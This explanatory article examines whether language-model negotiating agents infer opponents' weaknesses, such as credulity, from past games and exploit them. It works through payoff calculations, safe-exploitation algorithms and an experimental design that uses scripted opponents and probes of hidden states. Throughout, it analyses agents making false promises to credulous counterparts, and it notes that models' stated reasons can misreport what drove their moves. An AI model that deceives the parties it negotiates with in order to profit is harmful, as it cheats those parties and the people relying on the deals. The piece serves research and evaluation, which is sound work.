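# Whether language models learn opponents' weaknesses from their play and exploit them in later negotiations

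## What does it mean for a language model to exploit an opponent's weakness?

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. It becomes an LLM agent when developers give it a role, a goal and a record of events and let it choose messages and moves. Such agents already bargain for people. In *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long experiment that the AI company Anthropic ran in December 2025, agents built on its Claude models traded belongings for 69 of its employees. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without going back to the employees for approval. Agents that stay in a market for longer than a week will meet the same counterparts again, with a record of how each one bargains. A capable agent might use that record to find another party's weakness and exploit it in their next negotiation.

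For example, three agents, A, B and C, might play a negotiation game twice. In a negotiation game, players exchange offers or promises, and their payoffs depend on what they agree to or do afterwards. In the first game, B holds five tokens. C asks for them and promises to return eight at the end. B hands them over and C returns nothing. A, which can read every message, sees all of this. In the second game, B again holds five tokens, but now A is the player that can use them, by turning five into twelve. A has to decide what to promise B.

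### The five steps

If A promises eight tokens, B believes it, and A keeps all twelve, A has profited from B's trust. But A has exploited a weakness it learned from the first game only if it succeeded at each of five steps.

1. A observes the behaviour. Its record must contain C's promise, B's transfer and the missing repayment. Had B and C talked in private, A would have seen five tokens change hands for no visible reason.
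2. A infers a lasting tendency. B may believe promises in general, but it may also have trusted C because C had paid its debts before, or because it had no other use for the tokens. The episode is a guide to the second game only if B's trust extends to A.
3. A keeps the inference attached to B's name. An agent that remembers only that somebody fell for a promise may try the same trick on C.
4. A changes its behaviour towards B, and makes it a promise that it would not have made to a warier player. A model can write down a correct judgement of B and then play as if it had never done so.
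5. A gains by the change, compared with what it would have earned by treating B like a stranger.

A language model exploits an opponent's weakness when it changes its behaviour towards that opponent because of the weakness, and gains by the change. The causal link is the hard part to establish, because a model that lies to an opponent in their second game might have lied anyway, without having seen the first. A test therefore has to vary what the model knows about the opponent's past play and check whether the model's play changes.

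A needs an opponent model for the second and third steps. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the observed history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, its goals or the type of player it is. Here the history is the transcript of the first game, and the prediction is the probability that B will hand over its tokens on A's word. The term "opponent" comes from early work on chess and similar games, and researchers kept using it even when the other agent may be a bargaining partner or a temporary ally.

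Albrecht and Stone also list the assumptions behind such models, and two of them matter here. One is that the other agent's behaviour stays fixed. B has just lost five tokens to a false promise and may well be more careful next time, so the event that revealed its trust may also have reduced it. The other is that the modeller knows which factors drive the decision. If B trusted C because C was an old ally, a model based on the wording of C's promise will predict B's behaviour towards A badly.

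### Best responses, equilibria and cheap talk

The second game has three outcomes that matter, leaving C aside.

| What happens | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| B refuses | 0 | 5 |
| B hands over its tokens and A keeps its promise | 4 | 8 |
| B hands over its tokens and A breaks its promise | 12 | 0 |

A's promise is cheap talk, meaning that A loses nothing by making it and nobody is bound by it. An honest A and a dishonest A would both make it, so B cannot tell from the promise alone whether A is honest.

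A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other players. If B hands over its tokens on any promise, and there is no third game in which B could retaliate, A's best response is to promise eight tokens and return none. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The players are in equilibrium if A would break its promise and B refuses to hand over its tokens, because A gets nothing whatever it intends and B would lose five tokens by accepting. Both would have done better from an honest deal, and they can't reach the best joint outcome unless B is willing to trust A, so B's trust is not simply foolish.

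Exploitability is how much a player's strategy can lose to an opponent that responds to it as well as possible. For example, in a simple two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins whatever the other loses, A and B each show a coin. A wins a token from B if the coins match, and B wins one from A if they differ. A player that shows heads at random half the time breaks even on average, whatever the other does. If B shows heads 60 per cent of the time, A's best response is to always show heads, which earns it an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 tokens a round. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines exploitability in two-player zero-sum games as what a fully rational opponent can earn above the value of the game, which is the average result when both sides play their equilibrium strategies. The value here is zero, so B's exploitability is 0.2 tokens a round.

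By always showing heads, A has raised its own exploitability to 1, because if B notices, it can show tails and win every round. *StratFormer* (2026), a work on opponent modelling in games with hidden information, describes this as a trade-off between safety and exploitation: equilibrium play is safe but may miss gains, while a best response to a mistaken opponent model can lose heavily. A can compromise by also showing heads 60 per cent of the time. It then earns only 0.04 tokens a round from B's habit, but no opponent can win more than 0.2 tokens a round from it.

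Negotiation is rarely zero-sum and often has more than two players. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a measure for such games, which is the average amount each player could gain if it alone switched to its best response. If A keeps its promise and B trusts it, A could gain eight tokens by switching and B nothing, so the average is four. If A breaks its promise and B trusts it, B could save its five tokens by refusing and A could gain nothing, so the average is 2.5. At the equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching, so the average is zero. According to the same paper, results against a fixed set of opponents can overstate an agent's strength, because the agent may profit from those opponents' particular flaws while remaining exploitable itself.

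The equilibrium is also a less useful guide when there are more players. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that efficient methods exist for computing an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but that the problem is PPAD-hard in games outside that class, meaning no efficient general method is known. An equilibrium also doesn't protect A if B and C change their play together. In a free-text negotiation, a strategy covers everything an agent might write, so researchers can't in practice calculate exploitability exactly and have to use payoffs against particular opponents instead.

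### Four kinds of weakness

A weakness is a regular feature of an opponent's behaviour that another player could profit from. The simplest kind is a predictable move, as with the biased coin. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes the basic procedure for exploiting it. The agent starts with a prior count for each action, adds one whenever the opponent takes that action, and plays the best response to the resulting proportions. If A starts with one head and one tail and then sees seven heads in ten rounds, its counts are eight and four, and it expects heads two times in three. The method fails when the opponent's private information stays hidden after play, because A then cannot tell in what situation B took the action. This is usually the case in bargaining, where A sees B's offer but seldom learns B's limit.

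A habit of conceding is a pattern in a negotiator's offers. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had models haggle over an object that cost the seller 40 units and was worth 60 to the buyer. When GPT-4 was the buyer, the average price across seller models was 41, so the sellers gave away almost all of the 20 units at stake. A buyer that remembered a seller conceding that much could exploit the habit in a later negotiation by opening low and waiting for the seller to come down.

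Knowing an opponent's preferences is different from knowing its weaknesses, because having preferences is not a mistake. If A learns that B cares a lot about quick delivery and little about price, A can charge a high price for fast delivery. B's behaviour is regular only in that B wants the same thing from one game to the next.

Credulity, the weakness in the opening case, is the tendency to act on what other players say without sufficient reason to believe it. To detect it, A has to connect a message with a later action and judge whether B had good reason for its trust, which is harder than counting. Credulity is also harder to exploit. A can use a habit, an early concession or a known wish without saying anything untrue, but it has to mislead B to use its credulity. Whether that benefits A depends on how likely B is to believe it and what A loses if B does not. Suspicion has disadvantages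 too, as the table of outcomes shows. According to a Financial Times report relayed in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, Anthropic is considering how negotiating agents should assess the reliability of other AI systems without becoming more and more suspicious of them.

### How a model carries information from one game to the next

A language model computes each output from its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and its context, the text it receives at that moment. Ordinary play doesn't change the weights. A person who watched B lose its tokens would remember it without trying, but if the second game begins with a fresh context, A has no information about B from the first game unless someone has arranged to carry it over.

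Limited context can hinder an agent even within a single game. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six agents negotiate over a building project for 24 turns. At each turn, the acting agent received its initial instructions, the six most recent public messages and a prompt for the turn, so it could not see older messages. To compensate, the researchers had each agent write a secret plan, which they gave back to it at its next turn. In one comparison with GPT-4, games ended in a valid deal 45 per cent of the time with the plan and 28 per cent without it. The experiment covered only about 20 games per setting and used models that are now old, but an agent can still use only what is in its context or its weights.

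The way A receives information from the first game affects how much work it has left to do in the second. If a researcher places the full transcript of the first game in the context of the second, A must still do all five steps, which include finding the episode with C, interpreting it and connecting it with B. A may also fail to use the transcript. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, a survey by Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), reports that language models often struggle to retain and build on earlier information in games that need long reasoning. Alternatively, A can write notes after the first game and receive them in the second. The notes are shorter than the transcript, but they will omit B's trust if A failed to see that it was worth recording. The experimenter can instead write a summary, such as "B believed C's false promise". This does the observing and much of the inferring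 for A, so A's success is evidence only about the later steps.

The remaining way is training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights after a batch of games to make successful moves more likely. The model then retains a disposition, with no record that anyone can read, and the disposition need not concern B. For example, a model trained against many trusting players may come to make more false promises. Its weights can hold something specific to B only if B, or players recognisably like B, took part in the training.

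### What exploitation is easily confused with

An agent can do well against a weak opponent without having noticed that it is weak. In two of *Project Deal*'s four parallel markets, each participant was equally likely to be represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers, compared with $18.63 from other Opus agents. These figures could result from Opus exploiting Haiku's weakness, or from Opus haggling the same way with everyone and Haiku giving in sooner. The results of Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), in which agents traded books on employees' behalf, also suggest general skill. When the company reran each market with other models and other instructions,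 the choice of model affected outcomes more than the instructions did. Even without exploitation, the people Haiku represented in *Project Deal* got worse deals, yet participants rated deals by Opus and Haiku as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, so a person whose agent did give its weaknesses away might never find out.

Lying to everyone can also look like exploitation. When Bianchi and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to fake desperation and beg, its payoffs against a standard GPT-4 improved by 20 per cent. The tactic worked on a weakness in the opponent, but it came from the researchers' prompt, and the agent would have begged with any opponent. Similarly, in the example of the three agents, if A makes the same false promise to B and C, it has not singled out B.

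Retaliation comes closest to exploitation, because it does involve a particular player and its record. A may cheat C in the second game because C cheated B in the first. A is then responding to C's dishonesty, possibly to its own disadvantage, and has not found a weakness in C to profit from. The choice of victim helps distinguish the two motives, because A would cheat C to punish it for lying, but would cheat B to take advantage of its willingness to believe the lie.

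An agent can also use an opponent's habits without harming the opponent. In the game of Abdelnabi and colleagues, the instruction to infer the other parties' preferences helped GPT-4 agents find deals that enough parties could accept. When the researchers removed it from their best set of prompts, the share of games with a valid deal fell from 81 to 60 per cent. Similarly, A could conclude from the first game that B will accept a bare promise, skip offering guarantees, and then pay as promised. A would have observed, inferred, remembered, adapted and gained exactly as a cheat does, up to the last move. A's payoff alone will not always distinguish honest from dishonest play, so one also has to look at B's payoff, which is eight tokens if A pays and zero if A does not.

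## How should a record of past play be used, and how could a test detect its use?

A false promise has a higher expected payoff than an honest offer only if the other side is likely enough to believe it. A record of past play therefore helps a dishonest negotiator to the extent that it improves the estimate of that likelihood. Suppose A is about to negotiate with B and cares only about its own payoff. An honest offer earns A 3. A false promise earns A 6 if B believes it and 0 otherwise. If B believes it with probability p, lying earns A 6p on average, which is more than 3 when p is above 1/2.

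### From a record to a decision

A knows nothing about B at first, so it treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). In the counting method described earlier, this means starting with one promise believed and one disbelieved. If A then learns that B believed four of five false promises, the counts become five and two, and A's estimate of p is 5/7, the posterior mean (the average value of p given the evidence). Lying would earn about 4.29 on average, more than the honest offer. If B had believed only one of the five, the estimate would be 2/7 and lying would earn about 1.71, so A would do better to make the honest offer.

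A is still unsure of p in both cases, but for a single game it needs only the mean of p. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) relies on a theorem that the expected payoff against a distribution of opponent strategies equals the payoff against their average. Over several games, the uncertainty also matters, because A might lie once just to see how B reacts.

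The records help A only by leading it to treat opponents differently. If half of its opponents had believed four of five false promises and the other half had believed one of five, A would earn an average of 3 whether it lied to everyone or was honest with everyone. It would average 3.64 by lying only to the credulous half.

Now suppose that every lie, believed or not, also lowers A's payoff by 1.5 through lost future cooperation. Lying then earns 6p − 1.5, and the threshold rises to 3/4. Honesty is better against both opponents, since lying to the credulous one now earns only 2.79. A longer record could make lying the better choice again. If B had believed 16 of 20 false promises, also 80 per cent, the estimate would be 17/22, or about 0.77, and lying would earn 3.14. An agent that knows B is credulous and still deals honestly may therefore be making good use of the record, if it expects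 to need B later.

Small errors in A's estimate reduce its payoff only slightly. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* notes that the payoff changes continuously with the opponent's strategy. If A puts p at 0.55 and the true value is 0.45, A lies when it should not and earns 2.7 instead of 3. The same paper warns that a small, noisy sample can cause larger errors, and five promises are a very small sample. An opponent that believes half of all promises will believe at least four out of five about 19 per cent of the time.

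More evidence doesn't help if A considers too few possibilities. Ganzfried examines a popular method that starts with a few candidate strategies and weights them by how well they fit the opponent's play. In one of his examples, the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, but the method eventually puts all the weight on a candidate that plays rock only a fifth of the time, because it fits slightly better than the other two. An agent that sorts people into types runs the same risk. If A assumes that everyone believes either 90 or 20 per cent of promises, and B believes 60 per cent, a long record will convince A that B believes 90 per cent. A would then lie even if each lie reduced its payoff by 1.5, and earn 2.1 instead of 3.

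### Fictitious play

So far, A has used the record once. In fictitious play, the classic method for using it repeatedly, a player updates its counts after every round and plays the best response to the new proportions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the method is called "fictitious" because each player acts as if the others had fixed strategies, when they are adapting too. If both players use it in a finite two-player zero-sum game, their play converges to a Nash equilibrium.

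A player that uses fictitious play can do very badly against a cleverer opponent. In the coin game, A wins when the two coins match, so it shows whichever side B has shown more often. B can work this out and show the other side. If B also knows how A breaks ties, A loses every round. B's heads and tails still stay almost level, so B looks like a random player in A's counts.

The remedy is to add a small random amount to each option's estimated payoff before choosing the highest. When the estimates are nearly equal, as they are for heads and tails here, the choice is close to a coin toss and B can't predict it. When one option is much better, the noise rarely changes the choice. This method is called smooth fictitious play, and *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulation method for bargaining models on it. The paper gives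 a bound on regret, which is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual moves than the player did. If the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√t at round t, expected regret after T rounds grows no faster than √T, whatever the opponent does. The bound on average regret per round therefore halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, describes this kind of smoothing as crucial for such guarantees.

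The guarantee of low regret is less useful in negotiation, because regret is calculated as if B would have made the same moves whatever A did. Suppose B believed 70 per cent of A's promises because A had kept most of them. In hindsight, the best fixed strategy against those moves is to lie every time, but B would soon have stopped believing A if A had done that. A player can therefore have low regret and still destroy the trust it profits from.

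Free text causes a more practical difficulty. Liu and colleagues point out that players of a language game almost never repeat an action word for word, so A can't just count identical promises. It has to decide which of C's old promises resemble the one it is about to make, and the estimate of 5/7 depends on that decision.

### Opponents that feign a weakness

Counting past actions also works badly if B knows that A is counting. B can then mislead A, as a pool shark does by playing badly until someone agrees to play for money. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) analyse this tactic against learners whose behaviour depends only on how often the other player has taken each action. They measure the deception bonus, which is how much more a player earns from the best possible sequence of moves than from the best strategy it could announce in advance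 and stick to. They do not treat randomness as deception, since a player can openly announce that it will toss a coin.

One of their games resembles the coin game, except that the learner can also sit out a round for a negligible reward. The best announced strategy earns the deceiver nothing, but a deceiver that alternates between its two moves soon earns a point in every second round for as long as the game lasts. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, against a learner that always picks the action with the best past total, even approximating the best deception is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. But they also give exact methods for cases with few actions or a short memory, and a negotiator choosing between honesty and lying has only two options.

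In a negotiation, B could let A fool it on four minor matters, wait for A to try a false promise in an important deal, and then refuse. A would earn nothing instead of 3. This makes sense for B only if A's failure is worth more to B than what it lost on the minor matters, for instance because the two are competing for the same customer. A's behaviour must also depend on what it thinks of B. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that there is no deception bonus when the learner has one action that is best whatever the other player does. If A lost more than 3 in future cooperation with each lie, honesty would be best however gullible B was, and B would gain nothing by pretending to be gullible.

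### What safe exploitation guarantees

A can also limit how much it loses if the record misleads it. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) presents algorithms for this in repeated two-player zero-sum games. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), these algorithms guarantee the exploiter at least the value of the game in expectation. The guarantee holds against any opponent, including one that the exploiter has misjudged.

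The algorithms keep a running total of the value of the opponent's gifts, starting at zero. An opponent makes a gift when its strategy is not a best response to one of the exploiter's equilibrium strategies, so that it loses value even against a player that isn't trying to exploit it. In one version, the exploiter plays an equilibrium strategy until the total is at least the exploitability of the strategy it would like to use, and only then switches. It counts gifts at their expected value, so a lucky streak does not increase how much it may risk.

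In the coin game, this rules out exploitation. A's only equilibrium strategy, the random toss, breaks even whatever B does, so B's bias towards heads is not a gift, and A can't profit from it without risking a loss. This changes if B has a third option, forfeiting a token. If B forfeits once, A's account rises from zero to one, and A can then show heads for certain in one round, which risks one token. If B answers with tails, A's account returns to zero, and A has lost only the token B gave it.

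"Safe" here means that only the exploiter is protected. The guarantee concerns expected payoffs, so the exploiter can still lose in practice. It also requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for large games. Jeary and Turrini relax this requirement by replacing the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy.

A strict safety rule would often prevent good deals in negotiation. In *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021) study the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Complete safety would mean never cooperating, since the other player could always defect. They instead let a player risk a small amount at first and then risk what it gains from cooperation, and they find that a small initial risk can lead to nearly full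 cooperation in the long run. Similarly, in the game with the five tokens, B can secure five by refusing every promise, but if it trusts A once and gets eight back, it is three tokens above that minimum and has less to lose by trusting A again. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini propose a method for games that are not zero-sum. The player sets a safety margin and relies on its prediction more when it is more confident in it.

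A program can also wait for better evidence before exploiting an opponent. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) recommends exploiting only opponents whose play is sufficiently far from equilibrium. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) combines such a check with a cap on losses. Its program measures how often an opponent takes each action and puts a confidence interval around each frequency. It treats a frequency as exploitable only when the whole interval lies more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. It then computes a counter-strategy, calculates how much that strategy could lose to a perfect opponent, and uses it only if that loss is within a preset limit.

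In Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, Li and Huang tested the program on 24 scripted opponents. It gained 6.2 times as much as a simpler rule that switched to full exploitation only after proof that this was profitable. Twelve of the opponents deviated slightly at many decision points, and the simpler rule never switched against them. A cautious player can therefore have a record of a real weakness and, rightly or wrongly, not exploit it. A test of language models should supply a record long enough to justify acting on it, so that researchers don't mistake caution for inability.

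### A test with scripted opponents

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent to use the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. The agent was a neural network that learned by playing, not a language model. They tested it against scripted weak players, with the earlier hands either visible or masked. The agent won roughly twice as much per hand with the history as without it, and it also exploited scripted players that were not in its training. Because the same agent played in both conditions, general skill at poker can't explain the difference. The same comparison would suit language models.

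For promises, an experimenter could write two scripts to play B. The credulous script treats 70 per cent of promises as true and the sceptical one 30 per cent, chosen at random regardless of A's wording. Both send the same messages and make the same offers, so the new game gives A no way to tell them apart until B responds to a promise. Scripts are less natural opponents than language models, but the experimenter knows their exact tendencies, which do not drift. A receives a record of B's earlier games in only half of the new games. The table gives invented rates at which A might lie.

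| Opponent | With the record | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 60% | 42% |
| Sceptical | 20% | 38% |
| Difference | 40 points | 4 points |

The effect of the record is 40 minus 4, or 36 percentage points. The 4 points are subtracted because they may come from chance or from a difference A notices between the opponents during the game itself, such as how B reacts to an early promise. The test needs both opponents because any record of broken promises might make A lie more to everybody, which could also explain the rise from 42 to 60 per cent against the credulous opponent. A general increase in dishonesty could not explain the full result, since A lies 18 points more to the credulous opponent but 18 points less to the sceptical one.

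With 100 independent trials in each of the four cells, the standard error of the effect is about 9.4 points. Each cell contributes a variance of r(1 − r)/100, where r is its lie rate, and the four variances add up to 0.0088, whose square root is 0.094. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 18 to 54 points, so an experimenter could be confident that there was an effect but would know its size only roughly. To detect an effect of 10 points four times out of five, the experimenter would need roughly 700 trials per cell.

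These figures are valid only if the trials are independent. If A plays 20 series of five games in each cell and tends to repeat its initial behavior within each series, the 100 games contain much less information than 100 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between games in the same series, they contain about as much information as 33 independent games, and the standard error rises to about 16 points. Reusing one transcript in every trial is a similar mistake, because the result may depend on that transcript's quirks. The experimenter should generate many records from each script.

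### Which step each control isolates

The comparison in the table tests observing, inferring, remembering and acting together. If the lie rates don't change, the experimenter has to check each step separately to find where A failed.

After giving A the record, the experimenter can test observation by asking A factual questions, such as whether B handed over its tokens after C's promise and whether C repaid them. These questions are best asked in a separate copy of the conversation, because they could draw A's attention to an episode it would otherwise have ignored.

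To test inference, the experimenter can again ask a separate copy of A how likely B is to believe a new promise, and compare the answer with the script's true rate. Credulous players lose tokens, so A might notice only that B tends to lose, and lie because B looks like an easy target. To control for general skill, the experimenter can add a third script that haggles badly and earns as little as the credulous one, but seldom believes a false promise. If A lies to both scripts equally often, it has inferred that B is weak without identifying the specific weakness.

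A name swap tests whether A attaches what it has learned to the right player. The record now describes two players, B and D. C lies to both, but only one believes the lie. In half of the trials, the experimenter exchanges their names throughout the record and changes nothing else. A then negotiates with B, whose script matches the history under its name in both versions. If A has remembered who was credulous, it will lie to B more often when B's name is on the credulous history. If A has only copied a lie that worked for C, it will lie equally often in both versions, because both contain the same successful lie. The swap also exposes any effect of the names themselves. It tests memory in the stricter sense only if A has to carry the information itself, for example in notes that it wrote after the earlier game. If the full transcript is in its context, A can look up B's name instead.

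A's lie rates show whether it acts on the record, provided that nothing else differs between the conditions. A seller may have more opportunities to lie than a buyer, and the player who speaks first may get better terms. The experimenter should therefore rotate seats and roles so that A holds each of them equally often against each script, with and without the record. This keeps position from biasing the measured change in behaviour or the payoffs.

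The last step, gain, is tested by comparing A's payoffs with and without the record. Under the payoffs given at the start of the section, a lie earns 4.2 on average against the credulous script and 1.8 against the sceptical one, while honesty earns 3. At the rates in the table, the record raises A's payoff by about 0.22 per game against each script. A player that always lied to the credulous opponent and never to the sceptical one would gain 0.58 per game on average, so A gets a little over a third of the possible gain.

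If every lie also lowers A's payoff in later games by 1.5 and A lies at the same rates, its extra lies to the credulous opponent now reduce its payoff by 0.05 per game, while telling the sceptical one fewer lies raises it by 0.49. A would still benefit from the record, but only by avoiding useless lies, because trying to exploit B's credulity would lower its payoff. A test that stops after one negotiation would miss the later losses, so the experimenter has to continue the games and add up the payoffs over the whole series.

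### Why the agent's stated reasons are not enough

Asking A why it lied would be much easier, but its answer may not describe what led to the move. A language model produces an explanation in the same way as its other text, so the explanation can fit the transcript and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose A said that it lied because B trusts people too easily, and gave this reason in 90 of 100 games in which it had the credulous record, but lied in 42 per cent of games whether it had the record or not. The record would have changed A's explanations but not how often it lied. The opposite can also happen. A might lie at the rates in the table but explain every lie by its wish to win, without ever mentioning B's past. Asking for reasons before the move may also change the move, so some trials should omit the request.

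An agent's stated reasons are more useful for finding out where it fails. If A writes that B will believe a promise with a probability of 5/7, and then makes the honest offer in a game with no later rounds, it has read the record correctly but not chosen the most profitable move. This mismatch between what an agent infers and what it does is called a belief-action gap. It may come from a failure to connect the judgement with the move, or from a reluctance to lie, which many developers deliberately train into their models. To tell these apart, the experimenter can add a version of the game in which A can profit from B's habits without saying anything untrue, for example by opening low against a seller that always concedes. A model that uses the record there, but not where it would have to lie, can exploit a weakness but is avoiding deception.

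## Do language models read an opponent's habits in games without negotiation?

Games without messages are a cleaner test of the belief-action gap than negotiation, because a model never has to lie to exploit an opponent's habits. The habits are also easy to define. In the simplest games, the opponent chooses between two actions with fixed probabilities, and the model only has to learn those probabilities.

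In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested three models whose weights anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. In their main game, two players choose action A or B at the same time, and a payoff table gives the points for each of the four combinations. The researchers drew the points at random between 0 and 10 and gave the opponent a random probability of playing A. A program simulated up to 30 rounds by drawing both players' moves at random. The model then received the payoff table and the list of rounds, presented as its own past play, and had to reply with only the letter of its next action.

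The experiment covers observing, inferring and acting. It doesn't test memory, because the whole history is in the prompt.

### How a probe works

Sobotka and colleagues asked models what they had inferred and also trained probes, small programs that predict a fact about the game from a language model's hidden states. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that each layer of the model produces for every word or part of a word in the text. Later layers work from these numbers, so any information the model uses to choose its action has to pass through them.

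To build a probe for the opponent's habit, the researchers ran the model on 4,000 games in which they knew the opponent's true probability of playing A. For each game, they saved the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose its letter. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A training algorithm adjusted these weights, leaving the language model unchanged, until the predictions were as close as possible to the true values. The researchers used 65 per cent of the games to train the probe, 15 per cent to choose its settings and the remaining 800 games to test it.

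If the probe predicts well in games it was not trained on, the hidden state contains the information in a form that the model's next layer could easily use, though that layer may not actually use it.

Sobotka and colleagues compared the probes with the models' own statements on five hidden facts, and the probes were more accurate on four. Two of the facts came from the matrix games: the opponent's probabilities and the game's equilibrium. A third was an opponent's card in a simplified form of poker. The other two came from The Chameleon, a party game in which all players but one know a secret word. They were the word and the identity of the player who doesn't know it. The probes were not more accurate on the secret word, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary probe. Of the five facts, only the opponent's probabilities are a habit. A card changes with every deal, so a model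 that guesses it correctly has learned nothing it could use in the next game.

The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on the right answers to 2,600 games, while the models had to answer without practice. The probe might also do the inference itself, since it could learn to count past moves if the hidden state merely contained a copy of each one. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of predictor directly on the payoffs and moves listed in the prompt. This predictor did no better than chance on the equilibrium and on a harder task in which the opponent belonged to one of two types, so Llama must have done some of the inference in those cases. It did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's probabilities, so the hidden state may contain little more about a simple habit than the moves that make it up.

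### What the models do with the information

Sobotka and colleagues then calculated the best response to each decoded belief, meaning the opponent's probabilities that the probe extracted from the hidden state. In about 95 per cent of games, that response had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. Llama's own play closed 34.4 per cent of the gap in payoff between random and optimal play, equivalent to choosing the better action 67 per cent of the time in every game, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Acting on the decoded belief would have closed 96.2 per cent of the remaining gap. The models also failed to act on the beliefs they stated, so the result doesn't depend on the probe.

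The models clearly played badly, but this was mostly not a failure to use what they knew about the opponent. The sample prompt shows why:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Model plays B | 9.6 | 7.9 |

Here the model should play B whatever the opponent's habit is. When payoffs are random, half of all tables have an action that is better in both columns, and in many others only a strong habit would change which action is better. If opponents' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a player that ignored the history and always chose the action with the higher average payoff would pick the better action in about 86 per cent of games and close about 87 per cent of the gap between random and optimal play. Llama could therefore have avoided about four-fifths of its shortfall by reading the payoff table properly and ignoring the opponent.

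The 95 per cent figure also includes games in which the model could have gained only a little by playing the best response. Sobotka and colleagues compared the best response with the probabilities that the model gave to each letter, so a model that gave the right action a probability of 99 per cent would still have gained slightly by choosing it every time. They report that their conclusion also holds when they use only the model's most likely letter. Even so, the distance from optimal play is more informative than the share of games in which the model could have gained something.

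One cause of the bad play was Llama's preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to the decoded belief, but when B was the best response, it gave B a much lower probability that varied widely. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this preference but did not consistently raise payoffs.

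The researchers also tested whether the decoded belief influences the model's choice. They shifted the hidden state in the direction that the probe associates with a different habit, and checked whether the model's play moved towards how it plays against an opponent that actually has that habit. It did so in about 70 per cent of trials in the matrix games, where chance would give 50 per cent, so the effect is real but weak. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that the models may base their actions on a richer representation, only part of which the probe finds. Probes could still recover the information from the last layers, so it does not disappear before the model acts.

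### Good moves without good reads

A model can also choose well without identifying its opponent. In another experiment, the prompt described two types of opponent and the model had to work out which one it faced. One type might play A 28 per cent of the time and the other 63 per cent. Probes of the two larger models identified the type in more than 75 per cent of games. In a harder version, each type had one habit in red rounds and another in blue rounds, and accuracy fell below 65 per cent. In the hardest version, the prompt gave only the types' payoffs, so the model first had to derive how each type would play in equilibrium. Accuracy fell further or levelled off, and in some cases came close to chance.

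The models' moves followed a different pattern. When Sobotka and colleagues gave the models payoff tables in all three versions, the share of best responses fell from the first version to the second, then rose sharply in the third. In this hardest version, Llama chose the best response to the opponent's true type in 94 per cent of games and Qwen in 86 per cent, each a higher share than in the easiest version. The researchers suggest that the models may have responded directly to the past moves and the payoffs without working out the opponent's type. Alternatively, the extra descriptions of strategies in the easier prompts may have misled them. Either way, an experimenter who saw only the moves would overestimate how well the models understood their opponents.

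A model that responds well to a list of an opponent's moves may still be unable to write a description of that opponent that it could use in a later game, when the list is gone or the payoffs are different.

### Does reasoning close the gap?

An agent that negotiates for someone would rarely have to answer with a single letter and without reasoning first. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also tested three newer commercial models on the parts of the study that don't require hidden states. GPT-5.4 mini answered without reasoning, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could write out their reasoning first.

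For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap almost closed in games with two actions, where best responses to its own stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5 per cent of games. With three actions, the share rose to 28.1 per cent. The improvement over the older models may come largely from reading the payoff table correctly, which is harder with a larger table, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 mini made better use of the opponent's habits. Still, the result shows that the 95 per cent figure applies to three particular models, not to language models in general.

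The two reasoning models stated much more accurate beliefs in almost all tests and mostly lost the preference for particular letters. They identified an opponent's type better when each type had two habits instead of one, presumably because they could use the additional evidence step by step. Claude's written reasoning included estimates of how the opponent would play. The reasoning models therefore probably have a smaller belief-action gap, but Sobotka and colleagues report payoffs against best responses only for GPT-5.4 mini, so it is still unclear how much the reasoning models gained from their beliefs about their opponents.

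### Long histories

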